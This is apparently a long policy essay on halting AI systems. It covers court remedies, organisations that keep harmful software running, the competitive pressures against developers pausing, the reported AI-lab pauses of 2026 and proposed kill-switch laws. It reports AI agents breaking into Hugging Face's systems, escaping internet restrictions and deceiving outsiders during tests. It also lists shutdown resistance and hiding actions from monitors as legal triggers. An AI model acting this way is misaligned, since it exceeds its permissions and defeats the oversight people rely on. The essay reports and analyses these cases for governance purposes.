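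The main argument for remand without vacatur is that the people who rely on a rule usually had no part in breaking the law. If the agency only failed to explain its decision properly, it may adopt the same rule again within months, and cancelling it in the meantime would make those people change their arrangements twice. Sometimes cancellation would also hurt the people who sued. In 2008 the appeals court in Washington struck down a federal rule on air pollution from power plants. Five months later it restored the rule until the Environmental Protection Agency could write a better one, because the flawed rule would reduce pollution more than having no rule.

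Critics say courts have no room to keep unlawful agency actions in force, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which most such cases arise, directs courts to "set aside" those actions. Leaving a rule in force also means that someone can prove the government broke the law and still have to follow the rule. That gives people less reason to sue and the agency less reason to replace the rule quickly. The 2008 pollution rule stayed in force until the end of 2014, partly because its replacement spent years in court.

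If a court is less likely to cancel a rule once many people depend on it, agencies may also learn to rush doubtful rules into effect. An office gains the same protection for its software if it automates every district before anyone can challenge it.

Courts can reduce these problems by demanding evidence of disruption and setting a date on which the unlawful rule will lapse. A fixed date makes no allowance for an agency that cannot finish in time, but without one the agency can repeat the disruption argument every year. Remand without vacatur seems justified when it allows time for a correction that is actually under way. It is much harder to defend when the agency created the dependence after it knew of the legal doubt.

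### What an organisation owes to its dependants

When an organisation wants to stop an AI process that it has encouraged people to rely on, it owes them at least a warning, if it can give one, and help finding an alternative. Whether it should also keep a harmful process running for their sake depends partly on who suffers the harm.

At the benefits office, carrying on may both help and harm the same people. A weekly earner whose benefit the software cuts by a quarter would get nothing on Thursday if the payments stopped, so that tenant might well prefer the office to carry on for now. A tenant whose benefit the software wrongly cut to zero gains nothing from the next payment run and bears the harm while other people are protected.

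Comparing total losses does not settle who should bear them. Suppose the fault costs 600 households 200 euros each this month, including late fees on their rent, for a total of 120,000 euros. A halt would cost the other 9,400 households 400 euros each, or 3.76 million euros. Continuing is clearly cheaper, but the office could also give the 600 households 200 euros each before their rent is due, for about 3% of what a halt would cost the others. If it says it is continuing for the tenants' sake but will not make those payments, it is asking the 600 households to bear the cost of protecting everyone else.

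This remedy has limits. The office may not know which households the fault has affected, or may have no legal power to pay them. Payments could also become a cheap way to avoid repairing the fault. And money does not make up for every harm. Paying subpostmasters in advance, however much, would not have made it acceptable to imprison them so that the Post Office could go on trusting its accounts.

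Horizon also shows how hard it can be for the people harmed to make anyone listen, whereas customers who found their local branch closed would have complained the same day. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven branch managers in 2009. The High Court did not rule against the system until 2019, after the Post Office had spent about £100 million of public money defending itself. Most of the country learned of the scandal only in 2024, from a television drama.

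An organisation that justifies continuing a process by pointing to the people who depend on it should therefore also ask the people the process harms, not only those who already have its attention. It should also say how long the process needs to continue. Each year since 2019, the Post Office could truthfully say that its branches needed a working system that year. That was a good reason to keep Horizon running for another twelve months, but it does not excuse taking until 2030 to replace it.

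## Whether an AI developer can pause alone

Nobody depends on an unfinished AI model, and a company that stops training its next model can keep serving customers with its existing ones, so training should be among the easiest AI processes to halt. Yet in 2026 leading developers warned that they were moving too fast, but said that none of them could easily slow down by itself. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it, "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

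The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If one developer pauses, its rivals will continue.
2. A developer that pauses alone loses money, staff and influence over how others build AI.
3. Its pause makes the world little safer, because the rivals soon build equally dangerous systems.
4. So a responsible developer must go on.

The argument is that a developer that paused alone would lose a lot and achieve little. That may be a good reason to continue, but it doesn't show that the developer lacks the technical means or the authority to pause.

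The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that the developer is more careful than its rivals. RogerDearnaley states it in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going right if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning works for anyone who accepts them. However, every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals. If two companies each think they are 20 points safer than the other, at least one is wrong, and both keep racing.

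### The payoffs

In a simple game that models this decision, two developers each choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers represent how good the result is for each developer, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developer pauses** | 3 each | Developer 0, rival 4 |
| **Developer continues** | Developer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing if its rival continues. Each developer therefore continues regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had paused.

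Now suppose somebody can verify who has paused and imposes a penalty of 2 on a developer that continues while the other pauses. Continuing alone then earns 2, which is less than the 3 from pausing together, so neither developer gains by breaking a joint pause. But if both are continuing, the penalty does not apply, and a developer that pauses first still drops from 1 to 0. Mutual pausing and mutual continuing are now both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, a developer does better on average by pausing if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause.

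Imperfect verification makes this harder. If an inspector catches only 80% of violations, the expected penalty falls to 1.6, and a developer needs to be more than 62.5% confident that its rival will pause. If the inspector catches fewer than half, the expected penalty is below 1 and the joint pause fails. A penalty of 2 on anyone who continues, alone or not, would work better, because each developer would then do best to pause whatever its rival did. A government could impose that penalty, though two companies could hardly impose it on themselves.

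The case for continuing when a rival continues depends entirely on the difference between 0 and 1. If a developer thought its next system would do harm worth more than 1, beyond any harm the rival did, it should pause even though the rival would not. Both leading companies accept something like this, that competition does not justify continuing however great the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

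### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company expects of itself as its models become more capable. The first version, in September 2023, required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It let the company loosen these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The October 2024 version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The reasoning, which is also the third premise of the competitive argument, was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

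Version 3, published in February 2026, went further. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario on LessWrong, quotes the condition in an appendix. When Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, it is to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead. In the story the lead is two months. This commitment ends at about the point when pausing would start to put Anthropic behind, so it covers only pauses that the competitive argument does not rule out.

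*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, concluded that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". It acknowledged that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and said it was better to admit openly that self-restraint was not working than to pretend it was. The newsletter Transformer headlined its issue that week *The end of voluntary pauses*, but six months later both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily paused.

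### The pauses of 2026

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the first two of these pauses, which came after the companies' models had attacked or deceived outsiders during tests. OpenAI paused again in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also reports that OpenAI shelved a model and that Anthropic delayed training its latest model in November.

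| When | Developer | What it held back | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company |
| About August | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, one of them in a British government test of Claude Mythos 5 |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
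| 28 September | OpenAI | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | The initial training, or pretraining, of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better protection against theft of the model, and better alignment |

OpenAI's September pause followed a series of incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. In one, an agent in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and used public chatbots, which exposed users' images. No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

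The August pause was awkward for Anthropic. The company had said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

These cases show that competition does not make pausing impossible. Two closely competing companies stopped parts of their most important work, though no law required it, and both were still at the frontier afterwards. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it has not quantified the harm. The training pauses lasted only weeks, however, and a developer that can survive falling two weeks behind might not survive falling a year behind. The August pauses also roughly coincided, so neither company paused entirely alone, although each was responding to its own failures.

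The companies also kept selling their products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back from general release between February and June may be a better test of what a developer will give up. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That is his own estimate, but the company did hold back a product that was ready to sell.

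Outsiders cannot check the November delay either. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, as Tech Trenches notes, and the company will decide for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished training one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage of the work. Some evidence against this comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic had already stated there that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement could have had legal consequences. Anthropic probably did delay something, but it is impossible to say how much it lost by doing so.

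### Money, staff and influence

Both companies have raised very large sums from investors who expect rapid growth. OpenAI raised 110 billion dollars in early 2026, at a valuation of 730 billion. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised 81 billion, the most ever raised in one. The market valued Anthropic at 2 trillion dollars on its first day of trading and at around 1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

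Because of this money, a long pause would hurt shareholders who had no say in it, though the money doesn't legally oblige either company to train a model by a given date. In the LessWrong scenario, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its value for every day it pauses. Over six weeks that would be $84 billion, slightly more than the share sale raised.

On the day of the real announcement, the shares rose by 15.9%, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added roughly 200 billion dollars to the company's value. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, and anybody who had read the prospectus already knew of a delay, so the rise does not show that investors were rewarding caution. Investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, but the imaginary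 pause was much harsher, because Anthropic could neither release one model nor finish training the next.

Amodei argues that caution can bring a developer both staff and influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract recruits and its rivals then copy those practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

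If Amodei is right, a pause might help a developer recruit people who care about safety, which counts against the second premise. But he also says that the leading company has more influence over what the others do, so a pause long enough to lose the lead would weaken that influence. He admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

### How much danger a lone pause removes

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how long Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

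Anthropic's other new restriction would do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

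Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results from the same group's model, in which a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers carry on with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. All these figures come from one family of models with very wide uncertainty ranges, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

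The 14-day wait also tests how much Anthropic depends on its own AI, though only mildly, because its researchers keep the previous model and can use the new one immediately for safety work. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believes much of the increase comes from AI assistance. A developer in that position might find it easy to delay a training run but very hard to take AI away from its own researchers.

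Days of delay are a good measure of a pause's effect on dangers that any frontier developer would soon create, but a poor one for accidents that the pausing developer would cause itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI could make a repeat less likely by pausing until it had better controls, whatever Google or Anthropic did. Likewise, a thief cannot steal a model that Anthropic has not yet trained, and six weeks spent on security may protect it for years. The third premise is therefore about right for the long-term risk of losing control of AI, but wrong for much of the harm that occurred in 2026.

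The effect of a pause also depends on how the developer uses it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies need to spend the extra time on serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing".

### Pacing every developer at once

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The statement says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

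The statement asks only that a slowdown be made possible, not that anyone slow down yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan find that it implicitly claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow down is a good protection. They consider the first two claims uncertain but support preparing now, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. The benefits office's spare clerks were similarly valuable because they let the office change course later.

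*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which several developers would pause together if tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though their answers did not commit any developer to doing so.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

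- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can verify what it does.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

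Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace: AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents like those at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day waiting period would provide about a third of a year.

Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. By November the White House had nonetheless set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and issued an accord encouraging steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

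On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a further proposal. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait, and that lets the government block dangerous training as well as releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. The central difference, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, is that OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, without saying who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the game above, such an agreement would not hold, because without a penalty each company does better by continuing, even if it trusts the other to pause.

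Verification is difficult even when companies act in good faith. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access that employees have, because the companies want to protect trade secrets. If evaluators cannot see enough to catch most violations, a joint pause would be fragile for the reason the game suggests.

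Amodei would keep developing AI while coordination takes shape. Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly only if China refused a deal. On this view the first premise is too pessimistic, because what rivals do may depend on whether someone stops first. That is possible, but no one has tested it between countries, and a failed attempt would reduce the American lead.

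thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. In the November essay Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. If the other two are enough for him, Anthropic would carry on even if every competitor offered to stop, and competition would not be what prevents it from pausing.

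## Laws that require or empower a halt

A developer that does not want to pause, or an office that is afraid to, may still stop if the law makes it. Laws can require the builder of a system to give it a *built-in capacity to stop*, impose a *private duty to stop* on the company or office that runs it, or give a regulator or minister a *public power to order a stop*.

At the benefits office, a built-in capacity might be a setting that suspends cuts but lets other payments through. A private duty would require the director to act on the payday error. A public power would let someone outside the office give the order if the director did not, though none of these three measures would bring back the caseworkers.

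### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses all three devices. Most of its stopping rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that decides who receives public benefits.

| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14(4)(e) | The provider | Must build the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it, with a "stop" button or something similar, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" |
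| 26(5) | The deployer | Must suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities, on finding reason to think the system may be a risk even when used as instructed |
| 79 | The national market surveillance authority | Must make the operator correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most, and must step in if the operator fails to |
| 81 | Other member states | Must also restrict the system if the EU finds the national measure justified |
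| 82 | The national authority | Must require action on a system that follows the rules but is still a risk |
| 83 | The national authority | Must restrict, withdraw or recall a system whose paperwork stays faulty, for example because it lacks the required safety mark |
| 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | May make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

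The original timetable applied these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under the proposed timetable, nobody yet has to provide the stop button or suspend a risky system, and national authorities have few high-risk breaches to act on. The proposal did not change the Commission's power over general-purpose models, so Article 93 is probably the most important stopping rule for now.

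Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An authority can intervene in a running system only by ordering a recall, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disabling the system. The Act does not define the "safe state" in which the system should come to a halt. It sets the order in which companies and authorities must inform each other, but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

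The deployer has to judge for itself whether the system poses a risk even when used as the provider instructs, although it usually cannot inspect the model. The benefits office at least has an appeals officer who found the fault. Once the office knows about the fault, Article 26(5) would probably require it to suspend the system, and the article makes no exception for a deployer without a fallback. The director would then break the AI Act by keeping the system running and benefits law by stopping it. If the national authority allowed the full 15 working days for a correction, at least one more set of wrong payments would go out.

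Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a fallback. Under it, providers "may" make systems robust through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans.

### Korea and Vietnam

Since 2020, the head of any central government agency in South Korea has been able to ask those who develop, provide or use an AI system to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that they build the shutdown function. A company might therefore be told to use a function it never had to build, and could argue that not having one is good cause.

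Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. The power would probably not cover wrongly cut benefits anyway. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its AI safety duties, but only after an investigation.

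Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Deployers must report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall.

Under the law, systems that were already running have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The authorities can stop such a system sooner if they decide it risks serious harm. The extra six months presumably reflect how disruptive a sudden halt would be in those fields, but the law does not require anyone to use the time to prepare a fallback.

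### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez compared 40 laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Only seven contain any binding stopping requirement, and only three of those can be used to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's 2020 law.

The other four cover only a service or one customer's use of it. Under Chinese rules from 2023, for example, a provider must stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The provider must do this within 96 hours of discovering the change, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

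The remaining instruments either do not deal with stopping or have no legal force. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but their reporting laws do not empower the office that receives a report to stop the model. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying a model's development or release, but not halting one that is already running.

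No law in force covers three of the six sites where somebody could halt an agent: the servers that run a deployment, the processors and the power supply. No law in force specifies who may restart a system, or on what evidence. China's 2026 rules for human-like chatbots give users a little protection by requiring a provider to warn them before it ends a service.

The figure of seven out of forty fairly reflects how rarely AI laws deal with stopping, but it understates governments' power to stop AI. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas traffic code, which requires officials to suspend or restrict a self-driving vehicle that is unsafe to operate. Courts can also order a halt under general law, as they did in some of the incidents he studied. The American government used export controls, which are not AI laws, to take Fable 5 away from its users.

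### SB 1047 and the clause on critical infrastructure

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047. According to Perez, the bill would have required developers of the models it covered to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control, and to state in advance when they would do so. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability.

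SB 1047 would also have required a developer deciding on a shutdown to consider whether it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". According to Perez, the bill was the first proposal to recognise that stopping can itself cause harm. But the clause applied to the developer, which may have little idea how a water company uses its model, and did not require the water company to prepare for a shutdown. The more such companies relied on the model, the stronger the developer's reason to leave it running. Courts create the same perverse incentive when they leave an unlawful rule in force because many people have come to depend on it.

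Another Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, proposed a much narrower halt but also did not become law. If a user gave a companion chatbot two credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to hand over to a human moderator and stop talking until the moderator had reviewed the exchange.

### The American bills of 2026

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down.

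The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least 100 million dollars of economic damage

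The response must be proportionate, so the secretary could begin by restricting access. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check that it had done so.

These triggers concern machines that misbehave, so the bill would do little about most organisations in compulsory continuation. Robodebt's unlawful claims were far above the damage threshold, but the system did what officials had designed it to do, so its conduct would not have counted as unintended even if it had been a large AI model.

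The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, although OpenAI disclosed the attack two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The agents came from a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents escaped, but the model would still have been unreleased.

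The revenue test may leave another gap. Read literally, it exempts a new model in its first calendar year on sale, because the model earned nothing the year before. The secretary could close this gap, since the bill requires regular updates to the definitions.

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to 20 million dollars a day. For the smallest company covered, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. A company that earns 10 billion dollars a year from a model takes in about 27 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry such a company more.

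Senator John Kennedy's simpler AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy turned down Paul's offer of a study committee because it could cause more delay.

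ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* mentions two other bills, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes two proposals from November.

| Proposal | What it would do about stopping | Latest known step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Require a capacity to stop and let Homeland Security order its use | In the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November; Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends |
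| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Paul blocked fast passage on 16 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act, House | A separate bill with the same name and a similar aim | Tom Kean Jr introduced it on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, House | Have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced on 15 September |
| SAFE AI Act, House | Let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" | Three members published an outline on 19 November |
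| California's recommendations | Let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI's improvement of itself | Published on 18 November; the governor-elect plans to work on them with the legislature from January |

Paul blocked only a faster procedure, so the Senate could still pass Kennedy's bill in the usual way. But this Congress ends in early January, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced. Lieu will be better placed to help his bill in the next Congress because he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

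### Which kinds of inability the laws address

The laws and bills deal very unevenly with the obstacles that can keep an organisation from stopping.

| Law or bill | No mechanism | No authority | Unbearable cost | Unwillingness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers must build a stop into high-risk systems | Authorities can order a recall but cannot use the stop button | Not addressed | Deployers must suspend, but judge the risk themselves |
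| Korea's 2020 law | The minister can only recommend a shutdown function | Any central agency can require a shutdown | Perhaps a "good cause" for refusing | Agencies can overrule it if lives or bodies are in imminent danger |
| Vietnam's AI law | Not directly addressed | State agencies can require suspension | Existing systems get time to comply | Developers and providers must act after a serious incident |
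| SB 1047 | Developers would have needed a full shutdown | The developer would have decided | The developer would have had to consider infrastructure | Mostly left to the developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers would need several ways to stop | Homeland Security could order a halt | The secretary would have to consider infrastructure and backups | Fines and court action |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers would need a kill switch | The company would decide | Not addressed | Left to the company |

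Lawmakers have given the least attention to the losses a halt would cause. Product safety law may be part of the reason, because the EU Act's powers of withdrawal and recall come from it. People can usually manage for a while without a recalled product such as a toaster, and lawmakers who treat AI as a product may assume the same of its users. The American bills mostly address the fear that a machine will disobey, and the obvious remedy for that is a better way to switch it off.

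### Perez's proposals

Perez proposes reforms that would cover more of the table. Every company that controls a place where an agent can be halted would have to keep a working way to stop it there, and use it when ordered. Before deployment, all the companies involved would agree on a plan for interrupting the agent that binds each of them.

He bases his warning about voluntary cooperation on Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group could not force anyone to do anything "because they'd quit". A binding plan would help, but it may be practical only for large or dangerous deployments, since thousands of small offices may rent the same model.

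Perez would also let the responsible agency give emergency orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. An order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and state the conditions for restarting and who could confirm that they had been met. It would have to disrupt other customers as little as possible, and it would expire soon unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. Affected companies could get a prompt review of the order.

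To give such orders, an agency needs evidence from sources besides the provider. Perez wants deployers to see the provider's test records and to report serious incidents to the authorities and the provider at the same time. The EU Act has them tell the provider first. Perez would also require the authority to investigate when a deployer submits credible evidence, and to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and to get answers from the authority. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit evaluators, but only by contract. Officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, which suggests that a legal right to see the evidence could matter as much as the power to halt a system.

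The last group of reforms is meant for cases where a halt fails or does harm. Machines controlled by an agent would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service while their AI is off, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or supply water. Existing continuity rules, including those for American banks, cover recovery, but none that Perez examined requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI.

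Perez's minimum service proposal is the most relevant of his proposals to compulsory continuation. A similar duty might require the benefits office to decide only urgent cases by hand, which in the earlier example took a fifth of the clerks needed to decide every case. Perez does not estimate the cost for real services, and regulators would have to set the minimum separately for each kind of service.

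### Objections to legal kill switches

A switch that stops an important system is useful to attackers as well as to its owner. Perez accepts this and wants every stop command to carry proof of who sent it and of their authority to order that halt. The agent must be unable to alter these checks. His plan for several stopping sites would make it harder for an attacker to stop everything at once, but would also give attackers more people to impersonate. The Kill Switch Act would not connect the government to companies' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so a hacker inside Homeland Security could not turn models off directly. Providers that run their own models can already cut off every customer, as Anthropic did in June, so the law would add little to the risk for them.

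Abuse by governments is a more serious worry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials would probably be unable to use the power quickly against a cyberattack and were "far more likely" to use it wrongly. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic partly supports this concern, since a court found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

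The government removed Fable 5 without a kill switch law. Such a law could at least define the grounds for a removal order and provide a way to challenge it, though it would not by itself take away the powers the government already has.

The safeguards in the Kill Switch Act are fairly weak. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The order would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting. Perez's expiry date would make abuse harder because the government would have to justify the order again.

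Bureau of AI notes that neither California's "emergency" standard nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" standard specifies what evidence would meet it. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds are clearer, but precise thresholds can exclude harms that nobody foresaw.

The sponsor's copy of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which weakens the concern, also reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Thierer's better argument is that companies would meet the legal standard and then stop trying to do more, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". That can happen with any minimum standard, but many organisations are still below this one. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of organisations had no tested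 way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Many of these are probably deployers, which the Act would mostly not regulate.

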